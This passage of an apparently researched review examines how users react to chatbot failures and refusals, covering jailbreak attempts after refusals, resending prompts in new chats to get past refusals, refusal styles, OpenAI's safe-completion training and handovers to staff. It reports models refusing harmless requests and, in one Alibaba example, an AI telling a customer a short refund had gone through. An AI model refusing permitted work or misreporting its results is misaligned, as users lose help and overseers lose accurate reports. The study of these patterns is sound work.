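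Comparing different assistants does not easily solve these problems. Some models in the logs received 13 times as much harassing language as others, but most of the difference came from who was using each model or what they had come to try, rather than from the models' replies. The share of first messages containing such language, sent before the models had replied at all, already ranged from 0.2% to 7%. In messages sent after a reply, the range was only 0.3% to 2.3%. Much of the language was in requests for offensive jokes or stories and was not aimed at the model.

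### From bad service to jailbreaking

The customer service experiments could hardly have detected jailbreaking, even if frustration does cause it. The chatbots used by Følstad and colleagues and in the camera experiments followed prepared scripts, so users could not talk them into breaking a rule. DPD's chatbot, by contrast, could write whatever a customer asked for. The absence of manipulation in the experiments is therefore weak evidence of what the same frustrated people would do with a modern assistant.

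Whether customers try to trick a chatbot also depends on what they could gain. In most of the failures here, the chatbot lacked the ability to help or misunderstood the customer, and a jailbreak can't make it find a parcel it cannot track. Breaking its rules might provide amusement or revenge, but not the help the customer came for. A trick could be more useful when an assistant refuses a request it may be able to fulfill, or when it can issue refunds and a false story could get the customer money. Findings about lost parcels and misunderstood banking questions are therefore better evidence about insults than about attempts to get around a chatbot's rules.

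Revenge may still explain some jailbreak attempts. Crolic and colleagues argue that angry customers want to punish whoever let them down, and getting a chatbot to insult its own company in public is a more satisfying punishment than leaving a one-star rating. This motive should be strongest where the assistant represents a company the customer already blames. It gives much less reason to expect attempts against a general assistant that has misunderstood a homework question.

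An effective limit on what DPD's chatbot could write would have prevented the poem. A telephone number might also have prevented it by ending the conversation before Beauchamp asked for a joke, and only the number would have given him a chance of finding his parcel.

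## What do users do next when an assistant refuses?

Most users stop after a refusal. Kireyev examined about 22,200 conversations in which a language model refused the user's first message, and in 86% of them the user sent nothing more. In 7% the user tried the request again, and in a little over 2% the user next sent a jailbreak-style message.

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds chats from the site Zeng and colleagues studied, where people try out models. WildChat holds chats from people who got free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. Kireyev kept only English conversations whose first message got at least a slight score on an automatic check for risky content, since that is where refusals occur. This leaves out any refusal of a question that the check rated as entirely harmless.

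### How many people a refusal drives away

A refusal makes people more likely to leave the chat, though not with every model. Whether a model refuses is partly random, so Kireyev could compare refused prompts with nearly identical ones that were answered. Kireyev did this separately for each model in each sample of chats, and thirteen of these comparisons had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

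The largest drop, 17 points, came with the first GPT-4, from March 2023. Versions from November 2023 and January 2024 had drops of 13 and 10 points. The one model never trained as a chat assistant showed no drop.

Directly comparing refused and answered conversations overstates how much refusals discourage people from continuing. With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. Models refuse risky prompts most, and people who send such prompts often leave after one message regardless of the reply. The drop also depends on who is using the model. With the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in one sample of WildChat users and 2.9 in another.

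GPT-3.5 was unusual in that people seemed 8 percentage points more likely to continue after it refused, although the margin of error included no effect. Of the messages that followed its refusals, 41% were blank, which made the model reply again. Much of the apparent rise came from persistent people sending the same prompts repeatedly, and the rise shrank to about 2 points when the comparison used only pairs of different users.

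### What the others sent

Kireyev used a language model to sort the 3,046 messages that followed a refusal and 2,000 that followed an answer. The published percentages exclude blank messages and users who left. The percentages in the second column below include those users.

| Next step | Share of all refusals | Share of non-blank messages after a refusal | Share of non-blank messages after an answer |
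|---|---|---|---|
| No further message | 86.3% | | |
| Repeats or rewords the request | 6.9% | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak-style message | 2.3% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Blank message | 1.8% | | |
| New topic | 1.2% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint | 1.0% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 0.5% | 4.3% | 1.9% |

After an answer, the second row mostly counts ordinary follow-ups, such as requests for a shorter version. Complaints are eight times as common after a refusal than after an answer, as the theories of frustration and reactance predict, but still rarer than retries and jailbreak-style messages.

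About one refusal in 43 (2.3%) was followed immediately by a jailbreak-style message. This figure covers only the next message, so it misses anyone who retried twice before attempting a jailbreak. It may also be low because some of the "users" were probably programs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that the later part of WildChat contains huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation. Kireyev's sample for GPT-4.1-mini comes from that period. It has 20,690 conversations from only 1,017 internet addresses, and hardly any continued after either a refusal or an answer. Without that sample, the figure would be about 2.6%.

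These rates may be consistent with the British survey, in which 68% of people who had met a refusal said they had tried to get round one, because the survey counts people over their whole experience and Kireyev counts single refusals. Retries, blank messages and jailbreak-style messages together follow 11% of refusals. If everybody pushed back at that rate, a person who had met ten refusals would have about a 69% chance of having done so at least once.

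### Why 20% against 6.5% overstates the effect

A refusal affects which users stay to send another message, and that alone can raise the share of next messages that are jailbreak attempts. A tripling of that share after refusals therefore doesn't show that refusals triple the rate of jailbreak attempts.

In an invented example, 100 people each send a prompt. Ten are trying out tricks and will send another one whatever the reply. Forty will ask a follow-up question if the model answers, but if it refuses, thirty of them will leave and ten will reword the request. The remaining fifty will leave in either case. After an answer, 10 of the 50 next messages are tricks (20%). After a refusal, 10 of the 20 are (50%). The share more than doubles because fewer of the other users write again, even though the refusal didn't lead anyone to try a trick.

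It is fairer to compare attempts per conversation, which requires estimating how many refused users would have continued if the model had answered. Kireyev's appendices contain enough data to calculate this for each model. Across the 13 cases, about 19% would have continued, compared with the 14% who did. If the model had answered and 6.5% of the follow-up messages had been jailbreak-style, attempts would have followed 1.2% of the conversations instead of 2.3%. By this estimate, 1,000 refusals produce about 11 extra attempts, and the rate doubles rather than triples.

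Even that is probably too high. The 6.5% comes from conversations that the models answered, which on average began with less risky prompts than the ones they refused. People whose first prompt was risky enough to be refused would presumably have sent more jailbreak-style messages than that, even after an answer. A cruder comparison, without adjusting for the prompts, finds almost no difference. In the largest case, GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023, 36% to 41% of users continued after an answer and about 14% after a refusal. Applying the overall shares to those rates gives jailbreak attempts in roughly 2.5% of conversations, whether the model answered or refused.

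Some of the people who made jailbreak attempts after a refusal had also begun with a jailbreak attempt. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, the same user submitted a well-known jailbreak prompt twice, word for word. The user left when the model refused it and carried on when the model answered. If the user had replied to the refusal with a second trick, that would count as a reactive attempt, even though the user was already adversarial before the refusal.

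### Attempts that move to a new chat

Someone who meets a refusal can also close the conversation and start another. In Kireyev's data this looks the same as giving up.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced what people did across conversations. They took 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat and grouped near-copies into "edit trees". The earliest prompt in each group is the root, and they attached each later prompt to the earlier one it most resembles, so the tree shows where the user changed course or went back.

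Suppose a woman asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a stranded whale. She then sends the prompt again with the keeper's age changed. Later she goes back to her original wording and adds a storm. Her original prompt is the root, and the two later prompts branch from it separately. If she then changes the storm version to have a happier ending, that new prompt branches from the storm version. The tree is the same whether she typed the prompts in one conversation or four.

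Of the prompts with an earlier version, 94.2% had that version in a different conversation. Story writers on WildChat habitually opened a new chat to try a variation, so a study of single conversations would miss nearly all of their revisions.

Models refused about 23% of sensitive prompts, such as sexually explicit ones, against 1.9% of the rest. After a refusal of a sensitive prompt, users sent the same text as their next prompt within two hours 17% of the time. After other replies the figure was 8%, presumably because some people wanted another version of a story they had already received. The 9-point difference is therefore a better measure of how many resends come from refusals than the full 17%. Deshmukh and colleagues compared each user's behaviour after refusals with the same user's behaviour after other replies, so the difference isn't explained by people who often resend prompts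 also getting more refusals.

The average user got past the refusal with about 36% of these resends. Among people who tried both ways, resends worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the old one. Some of Kireyev's 86% must have retried this way, and others may have opened the new chat with a trick.

Refusals don't explain most of the persistence in these logs, though. Among people who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, the trees for explicit stories were 1.78 times as large. When Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at trees without refusals, explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. These users mostly kept going because they liked the subject.

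### Tricks in the opening prompt

Deshmukh and colleagues looked for the first prompt in each tree that contained instructions meant to override the model's restrictions, and 83.1% of these prompts were at the root. They did not count explicit content alone as a jailbreak. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that refusals provoke users, and they conclude that jailbreaking is typically an up-front strategy rather than a reaction to refusal.

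The other 16.9% appeared later in a tree, but not necessarily after a refusal. A user might have added the instructions after a disappointing story, or in case the assistant refused to write the next plot twist.

The method probably also makes some reactive attempts look like up-front ones. It leaves out prompts of fewer than 20 words, so if someone typed "write a love scene between these two characters", was refused, and then sent a long prompt full of special instructions, they would appear to have started with the long prompt. Longer plain requests can be missed too, because the method joins two prompts only if they share about half of their three-word sequences. Putting a few paragraphs of instructions in front of a short request would leave too little in common, so the refused request and the attempt would fall into different trees.

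The percentage is also a share of trees, and a few users produced many of them. The median user had one tree and the most active had 5,560. If that user opened every story with the same preamble, it would be counted thousands of times.

### Learned, habitual or borrowed

As the theory of workarounds predicts, someone who tries a workaround at the start of a request could still be reacting to refusals from weeks before.

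*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who kept insisting on a wrong answer to a statistics question until ChatGPT had reversed itself three times. About a hundred turns later in the same session, the student told ChatGPT it was wrong about a different question and resubmitted the same line, but this time ChatGPT kept its answer. The student used pressure, not deception, but the example shows how a concession can teach a user that pushing works.

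It is less clear whether such lessons last. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that individuals changed their behaviour very little. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and finished more tasks, but they already differed from other users at the start. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) similarly found that each person's phrasing in chat logs became more repetitive over time, but that different people's phrasing did not become more alike. According to related work that Hicke and Tomlinson cite, these patterns form in the first three to five conversations.

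That fits the idea that up-front attempts are a habit, but it leaves little time for refusals to have created it. A person would have to meet refusals early, find a way past them and stick with it. Grosse and Ebert's British survey doesn't show a steady build-up either, as very recent and very long-term users had tried to get round refusals more often than people in between. If each refusal taught people a little more, the rate should have risen with experience, unless newcomers were just playing with something new.

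Many people don't need to learn how to write a jailbreak prompt, because they can copy one. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from four online platforms, where 803 accounts had created or shared them. Twenty-eight of those accounts had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. A newcomer can paste in one of these prompts before ever being refused. Deshmukh and colleagues also found near-identical prompts from different internet addresses, though they thought one person changing networks was often a simpler explanation than copying.

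Someone who copies a ready-made prompt may have gone looking for it because the assistant kept refusing harmless requests, or because a friend had posted a funny result. The logs would contain the same text in both cases, so copying alone doesn't show which motive the person had.

### Refusals and poor answers

Refusals are only a small part of what users object to. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared three groups of assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: those followed by a positive user message, those followed by a negative one, and a random sample. Refusals made up around 2.5% of the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the three groups. If refusals were a leading cause of complaints, they should have been much more common before negative messages. Liu and colleagues conclude that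 people mostly react to unsatisfactory answers.

Negative feedback here is a broad and fairly mild category that includes rewording a request, correcting a mistake and asking for missing details. The automatic labelling was also weak. In the harder of two tests, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Errors this large could hide a modest link between negative feedback and refusals, though probably not a strong one.

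More surprisingly, the prompts that led to positive feedback in both collections were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found users praising the model for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A jailbreak-style message can therefore follow a successful request, which may account for some of the 6.5% that Kireyev found after answers.

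The student study gives a closer view of what happens when ChatGPT refuses people with ordinary tasks. Thirty-six undergraduates at an American university donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. About 7% of the turns were "stated limitations", in which ChatGPT said it could not do something. Most of the examples involve things it was unable to do, such as access current events, so tricking it would not have helped the students.

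In the cases that Ammari and colleagues describe, students either reworded the request or left. One student, hoping for a sample answer to an interview question, asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job as a community assistant. It replied that as a language model it had no qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Another student wanted ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When it said it couldn't see images, the student typed "dumbass" and never returned to the conversation.

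In this study, students used ChatGPT less in the week after it had stated more limitations, but students who encountered more of these statements kept using it for longer. Ammari and colleagues think that students who reworded their requests stayed and the others gradually stopped using it. The second result may also arise because people who use a tool for longer encounter more of everything it does. The model behind that result used 23 predictors for 36 students, which is far too many for reliable estimates.

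### What share of attempts are reactions

None of these studies directly measures how many jailbreak attempts follow a refusal, but they provide two ways to estimate it roughly.

The first estimate uses the edit trees. If every jailbreak prompt that appeared later in a tree followed a refusal, 17% of first attempts would be reactive. Explicit prompts in general were refused 23% of the time. If the later jailbreak prompts followed a refusal only at that rate, the share would be 4%.

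The second estimate combines findings from the demonstration site. Zeng and colleagues flagged pressure on the model in 1.14% of first messages. In Kireyev's data, most models on the site refused in roughly a tenth of their replies. If 2.3% of those refusals led to an attempt, there would be one for every 435 conversations, or 0.23%. Attempts after refusals would then make up 17% of the total when combined with those in first messages. Liu and colleagues found a much lower refusal rate on the same site, 2.5%, probably because they counted only replies worded like typical refusals. With their rate, the share falls to 5%.

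The two ranges match closely partly by luck. The first counts trees of stories, and the second counts messages flagged by a word list, some of them wrongly. The second also includes people whose first message was already an attempt.

Both miss refusals that don't appear in the logs, such as one that followed a short plain request or one in a chat the month before. If a fifth of the attempts that look up-front were really reactions to such refusals, the reactive share would rise from 17% to about a third. The fifth is a guess, and each further tenth would add about 8 points. A reasonable range for the reactive share is therefore 5% to 33%, but only the part below 17% is based on evidence in the logs.

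By the per-conversation comparison, at least half of the attempts that follow a refusal would have happened without it, so refusals cause at most a sixth of all attempts. Some of those refusals were also correct, and the person had no legitimate goal that better help could have met. For the people in these logs, the causal claim is probably true, since refusals do seem to produce some extra attempts, but the share claim is not.

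These people are unusual. Kireyev warns that both collections lean towards enthusiasts and testers. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users behaved more like Copilot's heaviest users than its typical ones. They also found that by the end of the period they studied, over half of WildChat's tasks were requests to write something, compared with about an eighth on Copilot. The story writers are an even narrower group. The most prolific one in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) returned thousands of times over several months to a single piece of fan fiction based on a video game.

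A bank's customers or a company's employees would probably make far fewer jailbreak attempts than WildChat users, because few of them arrive with a prompt copied from a forum. For the same reason, a larger share of their attempts could be reactions to a refusal. An operator can't estimate that share from WildChat and would have to track each person across conversations in its own logs.

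## Does a more helpful way of declining leave users less inclined to push back?

An assistant that won't do everything a user asks can still reply in several ways. Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose assistant how to get into her father's email account. He has died and she needs his insurance documents, but she doesn't mention that, and someone who wanted to spy on their father could send the same message.

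| Reply | What the assistant might write | What it does for her |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | It can't help with that | Nothing, except that she knows to look elsewhere |
| Refusal with a reason | It doesn't help people enter accounts that belong to someone else | Lets her correct a misunderstanding |
| Clarifying question | Whose account is it, and what does she need from it? | Lets her explain, but delays the answer |
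| Safe partial answer | Email companies have procedures for relatives of people who have died, and usually ask for certain documents | May solve the problem |
| Redirection | A link to the email company's page for bereaved families | Solves the problem if the company can help |
| Full answer | Everything above, plus ways past a password | Solves the problem, and the spy's too |

The partial answer or the redirection might serve her as well as the full answer, because she wants the documents and doesn't care about defeating the password itself. If the assistant gives a reason or asks a question, she can retry honestly by explaining that her father has died. If it only refuses, she has to guess what it objected to.

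One drawback of a clarifying question is that the spy can falsely reply that his father has died, a jailbreak attempt that the assistant would have practically invited. It is unknown whether the benefits of asking outweigh this risk, because the main experiments on refusal styles did not include clarifying questions.

### What people think of different refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies for *As an AI language model, I cannot*, one on requests a model could not fulfil and one on requests its policies ruled out. They compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated denials. Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

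A larger experiment also varied the user's purpose. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the US, who each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. In each exchange, participants imagined asking a neutral question, such as a request for classic jokes. Their imagined purpose was either harmless, such as compiling a light-hearted book, or malicious, such as finding jokes to turn against a group of people. They then read a prewritten reply, which was a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, a full answer or what the researchers call partial compliance.

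People preferred the full answer whatever purpose they were imagining. Partial compliance was second best, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal, which did worst. Explanations did slightly better than redirections, and both fell between partial compliance and direct refusal.

The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. Even opinions about which reply was ethically appropriate depended strongly on the reply people had just read. The imagined purpose had a negligible effect on the ratings overall, but people imagining a malicious purpose resented a refusal more than people imagining a harmless one. Participants were only playing a part, though, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to it.

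The success of partial compliance is less encouraging than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no mention of declining. The woman in the example might get a few paragraphs on how families generally deal with online accounts. Participants couldn't ask a follow-up question and didn't need the jokes, so they had little chance to discover that the reply hadn't answered their question. Someone with a real problem would soon find out, and some of the women interviewed about health chatbots complained of this kind of generic answer.

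### Refusals compared with wrong answers

An assistant can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the US 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were plausible but false. Each person also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, while others were told that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

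On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with refusals without a reason at about 1.2 on average. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 among people who were refused twice, but only to 1.4 among people who were refused four times, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The researchers used only two stock reasons, so people who were refused four times read each one twice. Reasons that addressed the question might have stayed effective for longer.

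People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group that received no refusals, where half the answers were false, and 3.21 in the group that received two refusals with reasons. Occasional refusals did not make people think the assistant's other answers were more accurate.

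These were ordinary factual questions, and the assistant declined by saying it didn't know the answer, so nobody had reason to feel accused. The results may not apply to refusals on safety grounds, but they suggest that a polite explanation can't make up for mistakenly refusing one request in five.

### How people vote when a model refuses

People voting on real requests also favour replies that attempt the task. On Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt, see replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using a classifier that sorted replies correctly 88% of the time in tests.

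| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | |
| Ethical caution, then an attempt at the task | 38% | 27% |
| Statement of the model's limits, then an attempt at the task | 30% | 25% |
| Refusal because the model is unable to help | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Reactance theory suggests that people will resent "I won't" more than "I can't", and the votes are consistent with that. After adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the replies, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. However, the two kinds of refusal answered different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price probably expects less of a chatbot than someone who asks for a rude joke, which may explain part of the gap.

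Voters were only slightly more forgiving when a refusal seemed justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's automatic content check had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. About 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals were not flagged, and many of those unflagged prompts were jokes, hypothetical questions or requests about cheating in video games.

Longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones, perhaps because some of them suggested an alternative. Replies that gave an ethical caution before attempting the task beat a normal answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. An assistant can therefore be open about its concerns without losing most of the goodwill. This comparison is better evidence for honest partial answers than the ratings of vague ones are.

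Unlike most people who are refused, such as the woman looking for her father's documents, Chatbot Arena users see a second model's reply beside the refusal. If that model answered, their need may already have been met.

### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training models to give as much help as they safely can. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models to judge the user's request and then either comply or refuse. That judgement could depend on wording: o3, which was trained the earlier way, fully answered one request for information about igniting fireworks materials and flatly refused a differently worded request for the same information.

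The new method has two stages. First, a model reads a request and OpenAI's written policy for that subject, reasons about the policy and drafts a reply. The draft can be a full answer, a general answer that omits risky detail, or a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. Another model removes unsafe drafts. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining drafts without showing it the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

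In the second stage, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each, which makes it more likely to write similar replies to the ones that score well. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goal with relevant alternatives and a clear explanation. A serious breach of the policy makes s zero, while a minor one only lowers it.

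With invented scores, the replies to the woman might compare like this:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, including ways past a password | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and a link to the email company | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Explanation of the company's procedure for relatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same explanation with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

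A bare refusal now scores almost zero, even though it is perfectly safe. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since a slightly less safe reply can score higher if it is sufficiently more helpful.

OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. The old policy depended on whether the user was asking for instructions or advice, while the new one depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A user who asks how car thieves operate can get a broad overview, but a user who states an intention to cause harm still gets a courteous refusal, even if the same information would otherwise be allowed.

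Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare a model trained on safe completions with a version trained to refuse that was otherwise the same. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers judged 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

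The reviewers also preferred GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completions, to o3. They judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. But GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the new safety training doesn't explain all of the difference.

It is hard to tell from the gains in helpfulness whether more users got what they needed. Automatic graders scored safe replies from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1 and a reply that offered only safety advice 2. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than a point, was on malicious prompts, so much of it may come from adding advice to refusals. The gains were small on harmless and ambiguous prompts, which are presumably what most people with a legitimate goal would have sent.

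### What other models do

In 2025 much of the industry's training still discouraged partial answers. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which score replies during training. The models often ranked partial answers last among the ways of declining, although people had ranked them first.

More recent models offer alternatives when they refuse. When Li and colleagues sent harmful prompts to 16 models, including several from 2026, 39% of the refusals contained useful help with something safer and 55% offered to help with another request. But refusals have become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with at most 4% for those from early 2026. Many refusals condemned the request, including about 40% of those responding to prompts about suicide and self-harm.

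*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a middle course between the old refusals and safe completions. It keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. For the woman with the email account, that would resemble the refusal with a reason and a link.

### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

The style of a refusal matters more to ordinary users if assistants often refuse them by mistake, and published rates of mistaken refusal vary widely with the test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat neutral Wikipedia text about 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Qwen2-VL, an open model, refused 23.4% of harmless prompts.

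Tests are easier to automate through the programming interfaces that developers use than through public websites, but such tests may also understate how often the public encounters refusals. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the ChatGPT and Gemini websites were consistently more restrictive than the programming interfaces for the same models. The websites moderated 18% of replies to a set of sensitive statements.

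None of these percentages describes a model released in 2026, and refusal rates can change within weeks. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 started refusing text about abortion medication in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Reactance theory predicts that people will resist limits more when the limits shift like this.

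Giving an honest reason for a request doesn't always help either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models run on an organisation's own computers refused more often when the prompt placed them in a criminal law setting. A defence lawyer who truthfully explained why they were asking could therefore get less help than one who gave no reason.

### Does a better-liked refusal change what people do?

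None of these studies recorded whether people retried or attempted a jailbreak after different kinds of refusal. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues collected ratings of prewritten replies. Yuan and colleagues graded replies without following what users did next. Pasch left out conversations with more than one prompt, partly because later messages might include jailbreak attempts. Li and colleagues say user studies are still needed to learn whether refusal style affects attempts to negotiate with the model.

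Two studies come a little closer to measuring behaviour. Zheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the assistant again, and direct refusals scored particularly badly. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, to model how refusals affect people's choice between safe and risky prompts. Neither study compares what people did after a blunt refusal with what they did after a helpful one.

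People plausibly push back less against a refusal they dislike less. But courtesy alone should do little to reduce pushback from someone who, like the woman, still has a job to do. The experiments can't separate the effects of courtesy and usefulness, because redirections and partial answers are usually both kinder and more useful than a bare refusal.

A better refusal could also lead more people to continue the conversation, including some who then attempt a jailbreak. In Kireyev's logs, about 140 of every 1,000 refused users sent another message, and 23 of those messages were jailbreak-style. Suppose a friendlier refusal led 300 of the 1,000 to write again, and only 8% of them attempted a jailbreak. Those who continued would be about half as likely to attempt one, but the operator would still see 24 attempts.

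That might still be a good result if most of the extra people got the help they came for. An operator would have to count both attempts and satisfied users to see that more people were helped but attempts hadn't fallen.

### Arguments against helpful refusals

A partial answer may give a determined user something to build on. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes present a harmful request as legitimate and then press for more detail. In their controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusing model on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were minor.

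They reply that a strict refusal policy can fail more badly, because a model that misjudges the request may provide everything at once, as o3 did with the fireworks question. They also gave o3 and GPT-5 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among the unsafe replies, 43% of o3's could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. This is good evidence about single replies, but it doesn't show what someone could assemble from several individually acceptable ones. The objection is therefore strongest in fields such as biology, where the missing details matter most, and much weaker in the case of a bereaved daughter and an email company's public procedures.

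Explaining a refusal carries a different risk, because a detailed reason can show users what would change the assistant's decision. If the assistant says it can't help people get into someone else's account, the daughter knows to mention that her father has died, but the spy also knows to claim that the account's owner is dead. The spy could probably have guessed this anyway, and people determined to get around refusals can find ready-made prompts online. The assistant can also name its concern without listing the details that would change its decision. A hint probably has the most effect on people who would otherwise have given up, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them use it to lie.

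Giving a reason can also make things worse if it amounts to an accusation. Li and colleagues suggest that feeling condemned may provoke people to contest the refusal. Even a kindly meant redirection can alienate a user. The man who told Tang and colleagues that his assistant no longer seemed to be on his side was reacting only to advice to see a doctor.

The preference for full answers means that a company that trained its assistant on satisfaction alone would get one that answered every request and made up information when it had none. Zheng and colleagues' participants wanted the assistant to comply even when they were imagining a malicious purpose, although the researchers had made sure that even the full answers contained nothing harmful. Nahar and colleagues' participants were happier with a falsehood than with a refusal.

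User satisfaction is more useful for choosing between replies that are equally safe. Even then, the best judge is someone who had a real problem and has had time to find out whether the reply solved it. A daughter looking for insurance documents may give a friendly, vague reply five stars, then change her mind a few days later when she still can't find them.

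## Does a timely handover to a person prevent hostility?

A handover can meet a need that the assistant cannot or should not meet. A bank's assistant should not skip the identity check for a man locked out of his account, but a member of staff might verify his identity another way and restore his access. Once he can reach his money, he has no reason to swear at the assistant or lie to it.

Many assistants give users a phone number or a web address instead of connecting them with a person. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written company policies into programs, includes a rule for telling the two apart. A live transfer, a support ticket for a human specialist and a promise that somebody will make contact all count as connecting the customer with a person. Giving a phone number, an email address or a general support page counts only as a referral, which leaves the user to find the person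 and explain everything again.

### Early and late offers

In *Chatbots and service failure* (2022), Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson found that when a chatbot failed, customers were more likely to turn aggressive if they learned only after the failure that a human employee was available than if they had known early on. The study used data from 145 participants, as Regan (2022) reported in *A way to prevent anger with chatbot failures*. It measured how aggressive people intended to be, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they typed.

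*Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, from Dootson's university, QUT, describes the proposed mechanism. A late offer of a handover made "emotion-focused coping" more likely, and this can lead to aggression. People who cope this way deal with the feeling a problem causes, for instance by venting, rather than with the problem itself.

The timing of the offer may matter because a customer who knows about the human employee from the start doesn't experience the chatbot's failure as a dead end. This fits the frustration-aggression research, in which blocked goals led to aggression mainly when the block was unexpected. Customers who get a late offer also realize that the company could have put them through at any time and spared them the last ten minutes. By then, some people are too angry to care about solving their problem.

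The effect reversed among customers who felt they were participating heavily in the service. They were more likely to react aggressively if the offer came early. Huang and Dootson had not expected this. They suggest that such customers value a relationship with the company, and take an early mention of staff as a sign that it has people available but doesn't think the customer is worth their time. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it could apply equally well to a late offer. A sample of 145 is also small for establishing that an effect reverses in one group of customers.

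QUT advises companies to mention the human option early. The finding compares early offers with late ones, so it doesn't support withholding the offer once a chatbot has failed. It also concerns being told that staff are available, and a customer who is told early may still wait an hour to speak to someone.

### What happened when staff took over at Alibaba

Much better evidence on actual handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI system that handled routine chats. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

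Each AI chat had a designated worker who could take it over. In an example from the paper, a customer who had paid 653 was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer asked where the money was. A worker then stepped in, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

Customers were less happy with a person ready to step in than with one from the start. Their ratings of routine chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale when workers had access to the AI. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour analysis.

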